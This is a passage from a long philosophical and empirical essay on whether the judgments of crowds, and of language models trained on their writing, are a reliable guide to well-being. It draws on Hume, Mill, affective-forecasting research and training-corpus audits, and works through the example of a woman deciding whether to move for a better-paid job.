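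The main objection is that something has to combine the contributions. Aristotle's citizens do this in an assembly, yet he lets them only elect officials and hold them to account, and he keeps them out of the highest offices. He also doubts that the argument holds for every crowd. In a language model, training and the prompt do the combining. A reply that lists considerations drawn from many lives resembles the shared dinner in Aristotle's analogy. A verdict requires weighing friendship against salary for this woman, and no writer contributed that. Adding more writers also doesn't improve the result if they all contribute the same thing.

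### The test of time

In his essay "Of the Standard of Taste" (1757), the Scottish philosopher David Hume treated lasting admiration as a sign of merit rather than fashion. His example was Homer, who pleased readers in Athens and Rome and was still admired in Paris and London two thousand years later. Authority or prejudice can make a bad poet popular for a while, but Hume thought that such a reputation is never durable or general. His standard of taste is the joint verdict of good critics, not of all readers. These critics have good sense and fine perception, have practice in judging art, have compared many works, and have rid themselves of prejudice.

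The same reasoning would favour advice about living that people of many periods and places have found good, and discount advice that was popular for only a decade. A training corpus contains some evidence of which advice people have gone on valuing, since writers keep quoting books that last. But pretraining gives more weight to text that occurs more often, and a recent slogan may easily appear more often than a passage of Seneca.

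An old complaint about Hume's standard is that it is circular, because identifying the good critics requires already knowing which works are good. Lasting admiration can also have causes other than merit, such as a place in the school curriculum, and generations who learned to admire the same books are not independent judges. Readers have admired conflicting advice about how to live for some two thousand years. Epicurus recommended a quiet life among friends, away from public affairs, while the Stoics told their readers to carry out the duties of their station.

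Hume restricted the test in two ways. He thought it worked for poetry and eloquence but not for systems of philosophy and theology, which are accepted in one age and rejected in the next. Advice about how to live resembles both kinds of writing. He also allowed that tastes can reasonably differ with temperament and age. A man may prefer Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty, and no standard can decide between them. Much of what the woman wants to know may vary in the same way. Whether having friends nearby matters more than a career may depend on her temperament and on whether she is 28 or 55.

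### Judges who have lived both lives

John Stuart Mill proposed a stricter test for judges in chapter 2 of *Utilitarianism* (1861). Of two pleasures, the more desirable is the one that all or almost all people with experience of both decidedly prefer, leaving aside any feeling that they ought to prefer it. If the experienced judges disagree, the majority among them decides. Mill also applied the test to whole ways of living, which he called "modes of existence". The opinions of people who know only one side do not count, however many of them there are.

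Mill's test can reverse the result of a headcount. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 1,000 people have written about offers like hers. Fifty have lived both ways, and 40 of them prefer staying near friends. Of the other 950, 60% recommend moving for the money. Counting everyone, 580 favour moving and 420 favour staying, but the 50 who have lived both ways, the only judges Mill would accept, favour staying by four to one.

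In practice, few writers on the web qualify, because most people who compare two lives have lived one and imagined the other. Someone who moved for a better salary at 30 once lived near old friends, but at a younger age and with fewer obligations. People who moved and later came back know both lives, but many came back because the move went badly, and many who stayed away did so because it went well. Neither group is a fair sample of how such moves turn out. For some choices, nobody can qualify fully. For example, a mother of sixty remembers having no children at 25 but has no experience of being childless at sixty.

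Mill anticipated the objection that some people who know both the higher and the lower pleasures choose the lower. He answered that they had lost the capacity for the higher ones, which is easily lost without use. That may be true of some of them, but if Mill can disqualify every dissenting judge this way, the test no longer depends on what the judges prefer. L. A. Paul raised a further difficulty in *Transformative Experience* (2014). Some experiences, such as becoming a parent, change what a person values, so a judge who endorses her life may be reporting values she got from living it. Someone who moves for a career may come to care more about careers, and someone who stays may come to care more about old friends, so each could sincerely recommend their own choice. Even someone who had done both would judge by the values they held after the later life.

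The woman could still use a chatbot to apply Mill's test in a modest way, by asking what people who have done both report instead of what she should do. The reply would still depend on which of those people chose to write, but they would at least be better placed to judge than people who have done only one.

### Practices that survived

Edmund Burke's *Reflections on the Revolution in France* (1790) gives another reason to trust the many, including those who never voted or wrote anything. He thought that each person's private stock of reason is small, and that people do better to draw on the "general bank and capital of nations". In the twentieth century, the economist Friedrich Hayek added a mechanism. He argued that groups follow rules whose advantages nobody understands, and that groups with better rules prosper and attract imitators, so useful rules spread without anyone designing them.

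A custom can protect people from a danger that no single person's experience would have revealed. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich gives an example in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). Bitter manioc, a starchy root, contains compounds that release cyanide. Women in the Colombian Amazon scrape, grate and wash the root, boil the liquid, and leave the solids to stand for two more days before baking them. Boiling alone removes the bitter taste and prevents immediate illness, but it leaves enough poison to damage health over many years, so a cook who skipped the other steps would notice nothing wrong. Portuguese traders took manioc to Africa without these techniques, and chronic cyanide poisoning remains a problem there.

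Survival, however, favours customs that spread, and these may not be good for the people who practise them. Suppose two customs start with equally many followers, but the first leads to larger families, so its following grows by half relative to the second's in each generation. After five generations it has 1.5⁵, or about 7.6, times as many followers, which is 88% of the total. This would happen even if its followers enjoyed their lives less. Hayek accepted something close to this in the epilogue to *Law, Legislation and Liberty*, where he wrote that man had been civilised largely against his wishes and had to accept this to raise more children.

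People also copy the habits of the successful, including habits that had nothing to do with the success. A rule can spread because it helps armies or rulers. Customs that spread in these ways can be old and widespread and still be bad for the people who keep them. The manioc custom clearly benefits the people who keep it, because it prevents illness and illness is bad for everyone. It is much less clear that customs about marriage, ambition or leaving home spread because they benefit the people who keep them. Circumstances also change. Moving several hours away meant something different when letters were the only way to keep in touch.

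A language model has indirect access to the knowledge held in traditions. Burke and Hayek value tradition because practices contain more than people can say, and a model trained on text learns from what people have said. It may have read descriptions of a custom, but also many confident essays calling the custom pointless. If someone skipped some of a custom's steps and saw no harm, their advice to skip them would look well supported.

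### When agreement is evidence

Aristotle, Hume, Mill and Burke all give reasons for expecting a particular crowd to be right. Kelly (2011), in *Consensus Gentium*, asks more generally how much evidence agreement itself provides, using an old argument that God exists because nearly everyone believes so. If ten people work out a difficult sum separately and all get 138, someone who has not seen the sum may reasonably believe the answer. If nine of them copied from the tenth, their agreement adds no evidence beyond the tenth person's answer.

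Kelly argues that agreement supports a belief only when the belief's truth is part of the best explanation of the agreement. Agreement can therefore fail to support a belief even when everyone reasons well. Kelly imagines framing a butler so skilfully that everyone reasonably concludes the butler is guilty. Because he planted the evidence, their agreement would give him no reason to think the butler guilty.

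On his account, others' opinions can stand in for evidence one lacks and provide a check on how one has weighed the evidence one has. Mill dismissed the argument from common opinion as "second-hand evidence", which only reminds a thinker to look for the reasons behind it. Kelly thinks Mill underrates the check, since a thinker who has seen all the reasons can still misjudge them. In *Is the fact that other people believe in God a reason*, Dobrzeniecki explains Linda Zagzebski's different defence of common consent. She argues that anyone who relies on their own faculties, as everybody must, has some reason to trust the similar faculties of other people. That reason is weak for a choice like the woman's, because it gives way once there are specific grounds for suspecting the others' judgment.

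People may agree about how to live for reasons unrelated to whether they are right. They repeat what their parents told them, speak well of choices they have made, and admire whatever their neighbours admire. Kelly points out that a plausible rival explanation weakens the evidence from agreement even if nobody has shown that the explanation is correct. He also compares a world in which everyone is born believing in God with one in which everyone comes to believe through experience, and argues that agreement is probably better evidence in the second. By the same reasoning, agreement that friendship matters would be weaker evidence if we had evolved to believe it because friends helped our ancestors survive.

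That last doubt affects some accounts of well-being more than others. If humans are born to enjoy company, then on a hedonist account the belief that company makes life better is true for most people, partly because of that inborn disposition. On an objective-list account, people would have the inborn belief whether or not friendship belonged on the list, so their agreement would be weak evidence that it does. A consensus may therefore be good evidence that close friends will make the woman happier, but poor evidence that a life with close friends is more worthwhile.

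Perhaps people should not simply adopt even a reliable consensus. Philosophers who write on moral testimony ask whether it is proper to take a moral view on someone's word. Alison Hills argues in "Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology" (2009) that a person who does so may end up with a true belief without understanding why it is true. This matters a good deal in practice. If the woman knows only that she should stay, and not that the reason is that she sees her closest friends every week, she will not know what to do when two of them move away. Hills's argument is a reason to ask for the grounds as well as the verdict, but it does not count against the adviser's reliability, and people readily defer on matters of prudence.

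### Whether a model's reply is anyone's testimony

Someone who writes "I moved for the money and regretted it" gives testimony and is answerable for it. The same is true of a friend who tells a woman considering such a move to stay. When a chatbot tells her to stay, no writer in its training corpus has told her that or said anything about her.

Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, observes that accepted theories of testimony usually exclude machines because they assume that a machine has no intentions, cannot be held to norms as a person can, and cannot be trusted in the full sense. Freiman thinks these theories model testimony too closely on human beings. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, a 2026 master's thesis, proposes treating AI systems as if they were human testifiers, as a scientific analogy, without claiming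 that they are. Others compare a chatbot's reply to an instrument reading, which can be evidence without being anyone's testimony.

Which of these views is right matters less here than what supports the reply. An instrument's reading is worth believing if somebody has checked the instrument against the quantity it measures, but nobody has such a standard for which of two lives is better. A person's word can be worth believing because one can ask how they know. The woman can ask a chatbot the same thing, but an answer beginning "In my experience" would be false, and the reasons it gives may not be what produced its verdict.

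In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik, Shalizi and Evans (2025) compare large models with libraries, markets and elections rather than with a speaker. A price condenses what thousands of buyers and sellers know into one number, and a model condenses a vast body of writing into something people can query. All such summaries lose detail. On this view, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier job applicants. Shalizi (2025) calls such models "a new form of information retrieval" and denies that they are much like minds. Many researchers would disagree, but a model could be both a summary of a culture and a capable reasoner.

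Traders who misjudge a price lose money, and their losses and gains push the price toward a better estimate. When someone follows bad advice about moving, nothing similar corrects the stock of advice that a model summarizes. Farrell and colleagues add that models are most accurate on situations common in their training data and least accurate on rare or new ones. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), Farrell and Shalizi describe this as a tradeoff: fitting a model for good average performance makes it serve small groups and unusual cases worse. They warn that a model may give no signal that it is dealing with such a case. A woman whose friends are also her unpaid carers could get the same advice about a job offer as anyone else, in the same confident tone.

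Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, asks which ways of arriving at a statement allow mistakes to be caught. If a laboratory states that a sample contains 3.2 mg of lead, calibration and later tests can expose an error. A model trained only on text might print the same sentence because such figures are common in lab reports. It inherits some effects of past correction, since many of the people who wrote the reports had checked their work, but it cannot catch a new error. Reynolds allows that retrieval, tools and feedback can add ways to catch errors, and expects training on human preferences to improve how a conversation goes before it improves the accuracy of the output.

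Writing about life does contain past correction of this kind. People have said they regretted a move, and others have revised their advice after reading them. The woman can also correct the chatbot directly. If she moves and tells it six months later that she is lonely, it can change its advice to her. But this correction comes only after she has made the choice, and it will not reach the next person who asks unless a company trains a later model on her conversation.

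*Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) sets out conditions, beyond correct output, for relying on generative AI in high-stakes work. The system must identify and communicate where its reliability is limited, and users must be able in practice to inspect and contest the basis of what it tells them. A chatbot that met the first condition would tell the woman that it draws mostly on people who have lived only one of the two lives, and that it cannot tell which of them resemble her. A friend who had never left home could acknowledge similar limits in his own knowledge.

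## Studies of what people in general believe about well-being

By Condorcet's theorem, a crowd is more reliable than its individual members only if they are right more often than not, and averaging removes only the errors that people do not share. Psychologists and economists have tested both conditions on ordinary beliefs about money, time with other people and major life events. They ask people to predict how happy they or someone else would be in certain circumstances, and compare the predictions with what people in those circumstances report. Psychologists call predicting one's own future feelings affective forecasting.

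These studies use reports of satisfaction or mood as the correct answers, so their results are mainly evidence about whether the woman with the job offer would be more satisfied if she moved, and much less about which life is more worthwhile.

### Money

Kahneman, Krueger and colleagues (2006), in *Would You Be Happier If You Were Richer?*, asked working women in Texas what percentage of the previous day they had spent in a bad mood, and asked them to guess the figure for people in various circumstances. The women who guessed about income (83 for each level) thought that people with household incomes below $20,000 were in a bad mood 58% of the time, and people with incomes above $100,000 only 26% of the time. The 64 women in the lower income group reported 32%, and the 59 in the higher group reported 20%. The guessers expected a gap of 32 percentage points, but the reported gap was 12.

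People were right about the direction of the link between income and well-being but wrong about its size, an error Kahneman and colleagues attribute to a focusing illusion. Someone thinking about income gives it more weight than it has on an ordinary day, when people mostly attend to work, meals and television.

People who imagine being richer may also forget how richer people spend their time. In American data for 2004, women with family incomes of $100,000 or more spent 27% of their waking time working and commuting and 20% on passive leisure such as television. For women with family incomes below $20,000, the figures were 19% and 34%. Women in Columbus, Ohio, rated work and commuting as the least happy and most tense of their activities. Some of the difference between income groups must come from low-income women who had no job, but the pattern closely fits the job offer, where the higher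 salary comes with longer hours.

Kahneman and colleagues also made the stronger claim that income hardly affects how people feel from moment to moment. Among 745 women in Columbus, household income had a correlation of 0.32 with life satisfaction but only 0.06 with happiness over the previous day. Later evidence goes against this claim. Matthew Killingsworth (2021) collected more than 1.7 million reports of momentary feelings from about 33,000 employed Americans and found that happiness kept rising with income well beyond $75,000 a year. In a 2023 reanalysis of the data, he, Kahneman and Barbara Mellers concluded that this holds for most people. The differences in happiness between income levels were modest, though, so people can still exaggerate them.

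Aknin, Norton and Dunn (2009), in *From wealth to well-being?*, found that the size of the exaggeration depends on the income being judged. In their first survey, 429 Americans rated their own lives from 0 to 10 and then predicted the rating of someone at each of ten household incomes. The predictions were fairly accurate from $90,000 upward and much too low at $55,000 and below. In the second survey, 315 people predicted how satisfied they themselves would be at each income and made the same mistake. Actual ratings rose only modestly with income (correlations of 0.25 and 0.11).

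Respondents saw ten incomes in a row and learned nothing else about the person, so they would naturally think about income, which may have inflated the predicted differences. The actual ratings also come from different people at different incomes, so they don't show what a raise does for one person. Still, if the pattern holds, people will tend to overestimate how unhappy the woman would be if her household stayed at $40,000. If it has $100,000, most people will expect more money to make little difference, and they will be about right.

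### Places and company

People make a similar mistake about places. Schkade and Kahneman (1998) surveyed large samples of students in the American Midwest and in southern California. Some rated their own satisfaction with life, and others rated that of a similar student in one of the two regions. Students in both regions were equally satisfied, but those who rated someone else expected Californians to be happier, partly because of the climate. Sunshine stands out when someone compares two places, but it matters less to the people who live there. For the woman, the salary probably stands out.

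People may make the opposite mistake about company and underestimate how much they will enjoy it. In *Mistakenly Seeking Solitude* (2014), Nicholas Epley and Juliana Schroeder told some Chicago commuters to talk to a stranger, some to sit alone and others to travel as usual. Those who talked reported the most pleasant journeys. According to Scientific American, a separate group that only predicted how each journey would feel expected talking to be by far the least enjoyable.

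A follow-up in London, Schroeder, Lyons and Epley's *Hello, stranger?*, complicates this result. In a similar experiment, 383 rail commuters rated their journey against a normal one on a scale from −3 to 3. Those asked to talk averaged 0.89, against 0.35 for those who sat alone and 0.41 for those who did as usual. This time the commuters correctly predicted that talking would be the most pleasant, though they slightly underestimated how pleasant it would be. Their predictions beforehand were 0.73 for talking, 0.40 for sitting alone and 0.19 for doing as usual.

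Schroeder and colleagues traced the difference to wording they had accidentally changed. The Chicago commuters had imagined trying to have a conversation, while the Londoners imagined having one. In a second experiment, with 148 commuters, people who imagined a successful conversation predicted a score of 1.00, and people who imagined trying to start one predicted 0.48. So people seem to know that conversation is pleasant but doubt that strangers want it. According to Chicago Booth's *Nicholas Epley Partners With BBC to Replicate Groundbreaking Study*, participants in the original research thought about 40% of strangers would be willing to talk, but every stranger they approached talked to them.

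The experiments make conversation look a little better than it is, since 11% of the Londoners asked to talk dropped out before starting, against about 1% of those asked to sit alone. The British Psychological Society adds that regular commuters may avoid a chat for fear of having to repeat it every day. The results suggest that the woman may be too gloomy about finding people to talk to in a new city, but they provide very little evidence on whether new acquaintances would make up for old friends.

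### How much of the error comes from the question

If changing the wording can remove an error about train conversations, wording might explain other errors too. Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012) argue in *Accuracy and Artifact* that researchers have often asked people to predict one thing and then report another. Someone who hears "Imagine that your candidate has won. In general, how happy will you feel?" may think the question is about how they will feel about the victory. Weeks later, the researcher asks how happy they feel in general and doesn't mention the election.

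Levine and colleagues tested this on 394 students who had a clear favourite in the 2008 American presidential election. Before the vote, half predicted how happy they would feel in general if Barack Obama won, and half predicted how happy they would feel about his win. With either wording, Obama's supporters predicted about 7.5 on a scale from 1 to 9, and John McCain's predicted about 3. After the election, students who reported how happy they felt in general were closer to the middle of the scale than they had predicted. Those who reported how happy they felt about the result were close to their predictions, with Obama's supporters slightly happier than they had expected.

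In a further study with 200 students, three quarters of those asked the general question said they took it to mean how they would feel when they thought about the result. Clarifying the question helped. Students who first predicted how they would feel about a disappointing exam grade then predicted a general happiness of 5.1 out of 9 for that week, while students asked the general question straight away predicted 4.3.

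Timothy Wilson and Daniel Gilbert, whose work Levine and colleagues had criticised, replied in *The impact bias is alive and well* (2013). They objected mainly to a meta-analysis (a pooled analysis of earlier studies) in the 2012 paper. They argued that it omitted many contrary studies, sorted studies by a faulty scheme, merged experimental conditions designed to have opposite effects, and miscoded some results. Levine and colleagues answered that the pattern stayed the same after they made the exclusions and recodings Wilson and Gilbert recommended.

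The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Levine and colleagues accept that people overestimate how much one event will change their general well-being, but dispute the size of the error. Life satisfaction is a general judgment, so the error is still relevant to the job offer. The criticism also affects how to interpret what people write. Many readers would take "I'd be miserable without my friends" as a forecast of an average week, though it may be accurate only for the evenings when the writer would miss them.

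### Marriage, unemployment and bereavement

The German Socio-Economic Panel, an annual survey, avoids most of this problem. From 1991 to 2004 it asked people how satisfied they were with their lives and how satisfied they expected to be in five years, both on a scale from 0 to 10. Neither question mentions any event. *(Mis-)Predicted Subjective Well-Being Following Life Events* (Odermatt and Stutzer, 2017) uses more than 180,000 interviews from these years to compare the satisfaction people expected just after a major life event with what they reported about five years later.

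The table shows the change in life satisfaction, in points, from each person's own level more than three years before the event, after adjustment for factors such as age and year.

| Event | Satisfaction in the first year | Expected five years later | Reported five years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widowhood | −1.24 | −0.62 | +0.02 |
| Unemployment | −0.82 | −0.38 | −0.16 |
| Disability | −0.65 | −0.49 | −0.29 |
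| Marriage | +0.35 | +0.20 | +0.07 |
| Separation | −0.60 | +0.05 | 0.00 |
| Divorce | −0.27 | +0.10 | −0.04 |

Odermatt and Stutzer found that newly widowed people were 1.24 points below their old level. Five years later they had recovered completely, a rise of about 1.26 points, but they had foreseen only half of that rise. People foresaw about two thirds of the recovery from unemployment and a little under half of the recovery from disability. Newlyweds overestimated how much of their happiness would last. The errors for marriage and disability are only weakly significant, and the study found no reliable error for separation or divorce.

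Gloomy people may be more likely to lose their jobs, which would make the unemployed look too pessimistic. Odermatt and Stutzer therefore separately examined 358 people who became unemployed because their workplace had closed. These people underestimated their later satisfaction by 0.49 points, more than twice the error for the unemployed as a whole. Finding new partners does not fully explain why the widowed were more satisfied than they had expected, since those who stayed widowed made errors of about the same size.

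It is harder to rule out that a widow who answers 7 five years after her husband's death means something different by 7 than she did before he died. If people lower their standards after a loss, some of the apparent recovery is a change in how they use the scale.

Experience sometimes corrects such errors. Odermatt and Stutzer cite research on East Germans, whose predictions were far too optimistic after the Berlin Wall fell but became much more accurate within about five years. But they all lived through the same upheaval and could watch its results year by year, whereas nobody can see the results of a move like hers before making it.

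### Right about direction, wrong about size

People can still be competent judges of well-being despite these findings. The Happier Lives Institute's *Affective forecasting* summarises research showing that people predict very accurately whether an event will feel good or bad. In the German data, people who had just lost a job or become disabled expected a lasting loss of satisfaction, and on average they had one. People who had separated expected their satisfaction to return to normal in five years, and it did. On questions such as whether unemployment makes life worse, a typical person's chance of being right is well above one half, and a majority would be a good guide.

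The women in Texas were also mostly right about direction, correctly expecting worse moods among people with low incomes, close supervision at work or no health insurance. They were wrong only about women over 40 who lived alone, whom they expected to be in a bad mood 41% of the time, against 28% for married women. The women living alone reported 21%, and the married women 23%. Closely supervised women reported being in a bad mood for 17 percentage points more of their time at work than women who were not closely supervised. The gap between low and high incomes was smaller, at 12 points over the whole day. If that holds more widely, the woman should find out what her new manager is like before she weighs the salary.

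Her choice, however, depends on how large the two effects are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five years after the move the salary would add 0.2 points to her life satisfaction and the distance from her friends would take away 0.3, so she would do better to stay. If people estimate both effects at twice their real size, they get 0.4 and 0.6 and still choose correctly. If they exaggerate the effect of money 2.6 times, as the Texas women did with income and mood, and the effect of losing friends only 1.5 times, they get 0.52 and 0.45 and wrongly tell her to go, even though they all know that money helps and distance hurts.

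It is therefore crucial whether people overrate money more than friendship, and the evidence on this is thin. *Happiness research* (2019), a University of Basel press release on Odermatt and Stutzer's work, says that people are especially likely to mispredict their well-being when they trade off different areas of life, because they adapt easily to material goods and less easily to social circumstances. That suggests people do overrate money. But the study did not examine possessions, and its widowed participants adapted almost completely to a very great social loss.

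### Reports from people who have been there

Daniel Gilbert, Matthew Killingsworth and colleagues (2009), in *The Surprising Power of Neighborly Advice*, tested whether people predict their feelings about an experience more accurately from the report of someone who has already had it than by imagining it themselves. In one experiment, 25 women predicted how much they would enjoy a five-minute speed date. Some saw the man's photograph and profile, while others learned only how much another woman had enjoyed meeting him. Those given only the other woman's rating predicted more accurately. In a second experiment, 88 students predicted how they would feel about another student's assessment of them, and again they predicted more accurately from another person's reaction than from information about the event.

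Participants thought that information about the event would have helped them more than another person's report. The experiments were small and used students from the same social circle and events that lasted minutes, so they can't show that a stranger's report would predict equally well how years in another city would go.

A simple calculation shows when reports should help. Suppose the effect of a move like hers on satisfaction varies around a common value with variance 1, because people and circumstances differ. Suppose also that people who only imagine the move overrate it by 0.8 on average, and that each person's forecast for themselves has a further random error with variance 0.81.

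Her own forecast takes her temperament into account, so its expected squared error is 0.8² + 0.81 = 1.45. A report from one person who moved contains no forecasting error, but it is about somebody else, and the difference between two people has a variance of 2. If she averages *n* reports, the movers' personal differences tend to cancel out but her own remains, so the expected squared error is 1 + 1/*n*. The average forecast of a huge crowd of people who only imagine the move still has the shared error of 0.8, and it also ignores what is particular to her.

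| Basis of the prediction | Expected squared error |
|---|---|
| Her own forecast | 1.45 |
| One mover's report | 2.00 |
| Average of ten movers' reports | 1.10 |
| Average of a million movers' reports | 1.00 |
| Average of a million people's forecasts | 1.64 |

With these numbers, the average of three reports from people who have moved is more accurate than her own forecast, while the average of a million opinions from people who have never moved is less accurate. Averaging removes individual differences in both cases, but only the reports are free of the error that comes from imagining a life.

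### Crowds in matters of taste

Reports are less useful when people differ more. If the variance between people were 2 instead of 1, even a million reports would have an expected squared error of 2, and she would do better to trust her own forecast. The variance is smaller among people who resemble her, so ten of their reports may be more useful than a million from people in general.

In *The Wisdom of Crowds in Matters of Taste*, Johannes Müller-Trede and colleagues (2018) modeled when other people's judgments can help a person predict their own enjoyment. They tested the model in two laboratory experiments, where people judged how much they would enjoy pieces of music and short films. Other people's judgments could make these predictions more accurate, even though tastes differed. The gain depended on how diverse the crowd was, how similar its preferences were to the person's own, and how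 sharply people distinguished between what they liked more and less.

Everyone in such an experiment judges the same song, but people who moved for a job each made a different move, so their reports vary for reasons other than taste. Someone who left three friends behind at 28 and someone who left a sick mother at 55 may both write that they moved for money and regretted it.

### When the crowd has read itself

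Jan Lorenz and colleagues (2011), in *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect*, showed that a crowd can come to agree without becoming more accurate. They paid 144 students in Zurich for accurate estimates of facts about Swiss geography and crime. Each student estimated every quantity five times, and some saw other students' estimates between rounds. Among those who did, estimates moved closer together and confidence grew, but the group's average came no nearer to the truth.

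If people's guesses move closer together while their average stays equally wrong, the averaging identity implies that the average squared error of the guesses falls. Looking at other people's answers can therefore be sensible for each person even when it doesn't make the group's average more accurate. Someone who consulted the group afterwards could easily mistake its agreement for independent confirmation.

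Those students answered questions with known answers and earned money for getting close to them. People who write about careers and friendship have no known answers to check against and aren't paid for accuracy. They have also usually read much of what others have written, so they have more reason to follow one another. Reports of actual moves are probably less affected than opinions, because what happened to the writer limits what they can honestly say. Even so, someone who has often read that people regret moving for money may remember their own move as a regret.

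It also matters how long after an event a report was written. In the German survey, newlyweds were 0.35 points above their old level in the first year and hardly above it five years later. The newly widowed changed far more. A post written three months after a move describes a time when the salary is still new and the loneliness may be at its worst. If the woman wants to know how she will feel in five years, she should look for people who moved at least five years ago.

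Even an honest report from the right moment depends on what its writer was thinking about. In an experiment that both Kahneman and colleagues and Schkade and Kahneman describe, students reported how happy they were and how many dates they had been on in the past month. When the happiness question came first, the answers were almost unrelated (the two papers give correlations of −0.012 and 0.12). When the dating question came first, the correlation was 0.66. Someone who replies to a post titled "Was it worth leaving your friends?" has just been thinking about friends, so they will probably overstate how much friends matter in an ordinary week.

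## Studies of the training text and of what models learn from it

Reports from people who moved for a job can help the woman with the offer only if a fair sample of movers wrote them and a model learns more from them than from the slogans around them. Researchers have studied the first condition by auditing large collections of text and the second by training models on documents that contradict each other.

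### Where the text comes from

The largest AI companies do not publish their training data, so auditors study public collections of text (corpora). A typical one, C4, contains more than 156 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), according to *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021). *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) found that English made up 96% to 100% of the documents in each of nine corpora. The makers of these corpora mostly wanted English text, so the figure reflects their choice more than the share of English on the web. The same audit sampled 100,000 web addresses from each of five corpora and estimated where the servers were. Most were in the United States, and most of the rest were in other English-speaking countries. Server location is only a rough guide to where the writers live, since a server in Virginia may host a blog written in Kenya.

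In some countries, most people expect adult children to live near their parents and would hear the woman's question differently. Little of this text probably comes from those countries, which may be one reason models match survey answers less closely where people put little online.

It is also hard to tell where English text comes from. *FineWeb-CLaR* (2026) points out that the makers of large web corpora sort them mainly by language rather than region, so English pages from Lagos and London end up together. *Mapping Languages and Demographics with Georeferenced Corpora* (2020) describes a partial solution. It assigns a page to a country by the ending of its address, such as .ca for Canada, though this cannot place pages whose addresses end in .com. The method produced 16.65 billion words of web text to compare with each region's population. The study also collected 4.14 billion words from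 tweets with a known city.

Many documents also repeat one another. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, searched 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 and found that 18.9% were near-copies of an article from another outlet. They consider this a lower bound, because their sample held only about 28% of the full collection, so the matching article was often missing. Of 150 matched pairs they checked, 52 were news-agency stories, 40 came from papers with the same owner, 22 were syndicated pieces and 27 were false matches. Their program recognised 92% of lightly edited reprints but none of 600 rewrites by three language models. So an advice column about following a job to another city could enter a corpus forty times and, if the copies were reworded, escape a program that removes duplicates.

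### Who writes, and when

The Pew Research Center reported in *Sizing Up Twitter Users* (2019) that among American adults on Twitter, the most active 10% wrote 80% of the tweets, while the median user among the rest posted about twice a month. If output were equal within the top 10% and within the rest, the formula for unequal output would give 1,000 such users the weight of about 155 who all wrote the same amount. As the example of groups A and B showed, the result could be much worse if the prolific writers were also poorer judges. Pew's figures don't show whether they are.

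People also write far more about some subjects than others, and the amount has little to do with how often those subjects come up in life. In *Diagnosing our datasets*, Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (2025) counted how often doctors' shorthand appears in a large set of hospital discharge notes and estimated how many documents in Dolma, a public training corpus, use the same shorthand in its medical sense.

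| Shorthand | Meaning | Uses in hospital notes | Documents in Dolma |
|---|---|---|---|
| EOMI | Eye movements normal | 179,351 | 875 |
| AVSS | No fever, vital signs stable | 10,766 | 12 |
| AFIB | Atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder | 82,950 | 111,475 |
| GBM | Glioblastoma, a brain cancer | 1,824 | 204,479 |

Doctors have to record normal findings, but people rarely write web pages about having normal eye movements. Part of the gap between doctors' notes and web text comes from shorthand, since a website for patients would spell these phrases out. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if people write about what frightens or puzzles them. They probably write just as little about a move that turned out about as well as staying put would have.

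People also write more when something is happening. Twenty of the people interviewed for *Revealing Cumulative Risks in Online Personal Information* (2022) said that life events led them to post more, and 19 said the same of world events or causes. On the anonymous student pages studied in *Anxiety, Alcohol, and Academics* (2015), posts about university events outnumbered posts about world events, and end-of-term events came up most. Both studies are small, but they fit common experience. People are more likely to write when they marry, move to a new city or take an exam than during an uneventful year.

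Written accounts can misrepresent how often a choice turns out well if people with some outcomes write more often than others. Suppose 1,000 people move for a better salary. Life stays about as good for 600 of them, gets much better for 200 and gets much worse for 200. If 1% of the first group, 5% of the second and 10% of the third write about it, there will be 6 indifferent accounts, 10 happy ones and 20 unhappy ones. Although all 36 writers are honest, more than half of the accounts describe a move that went badly, when only a fifth of the moves did. Other posting rates could make the moves look better than they were, and the accounts alone don't reveal the rates.

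The direction of the bias probably depends on the subject. Recruiters, employers and career coaches write much of the text about careers, and they have something to sell. Employees who write under their own names know that a future employer may read it, and some people in the 2022 interview study thought that having too little about oneself online could harm one's job prospects. Writing about divorce is more often anonymous, and much of it probably comes from people in the middle of one. In the German survey, that was a low point that had passed five years later. Religious institutions and people who have recently found or left a faith write a great deal about it, while people who attend out of habit have little reason to write. These are guesses about motives, but they make it unlikely that one correction would suit every subject.

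### Whether mass text tracks how lives go

Text could still be a good guide to well-being if the distortions were small or cancelled out. Jaidka, Giorgi and colleagues tested this in *Estimating geographic subjective well-being from Twitter* (2020) by comparing more than a billion American tweets with 1.73 million answers to a Gallup survey, both from 2009 to 2015, across 1,208 counties.

The simplest way to estimate happiness from text is to count words. One word list, LabMT, contains about 10,000 common words that paid online workers rated from sad to happy. Counties whose tweets scored higher on it reported lower life satisfaction, with a correlation of −0.27. A widely used list of positive words gave −0.21. A few very frequent words caused much of this mismatch. "Lol", "love" and "good" made up about a quarter of the positive words on the second list, and people used them more in poorer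 and less satisfied counties, especially in the South. Words such as "frustrating" and "embarrassing" were more common in happier counties, probably because older and better educated people used them. Removing three words from the second list changed its correlation with reported happiness from −0.13 to 0.13.

Computer models that had learned the link between language and survey answers did much better. The best, which Jaidka and colleagues trained directly on the county results, reached correlations between 0.51 and 0.64. The makeup of Twitter was not the main problem. Its users were younger and more urban than the population, and Gallup's respondents were older and wealthier, but adjusting both samples to match the census hardly changed the results.

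Controlling for income and education removed most of the links between language and well-being, so the tweets largely reflected how prosperous a county was. Among 2,321 Facebook users who had answered the same questions, the correlations for individuals were below 0.25, so language accounted for less than about 6% of the variation in their answers, which is too little to tell whether one writer's move went well.

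Text evidently carries information about how lives go, but Jaidka and colleagues needed survey answers to extract it, and pretraining doesn't pair text with such answers. A language model can use context to tell an amused "lol" from a bitter one, so it should avoid the cruder mistakes that come from counting words. It might still take cheerful, fluent writing about a way of life as a sign that the life is good.

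Most of this research also provides little evidence about the other things that matter. *Life Satisfaction and the Pursuit of Happiness on Twitter* observes that studies of "happiness" on social media mostly measure passing mood, not satisfaction with life. *The assessment of psychological richness, meaning, and happiness* extends the approach to how meaningful and psychologically rich people consider their lives, but it again uses self-reports as the standard of comparison.

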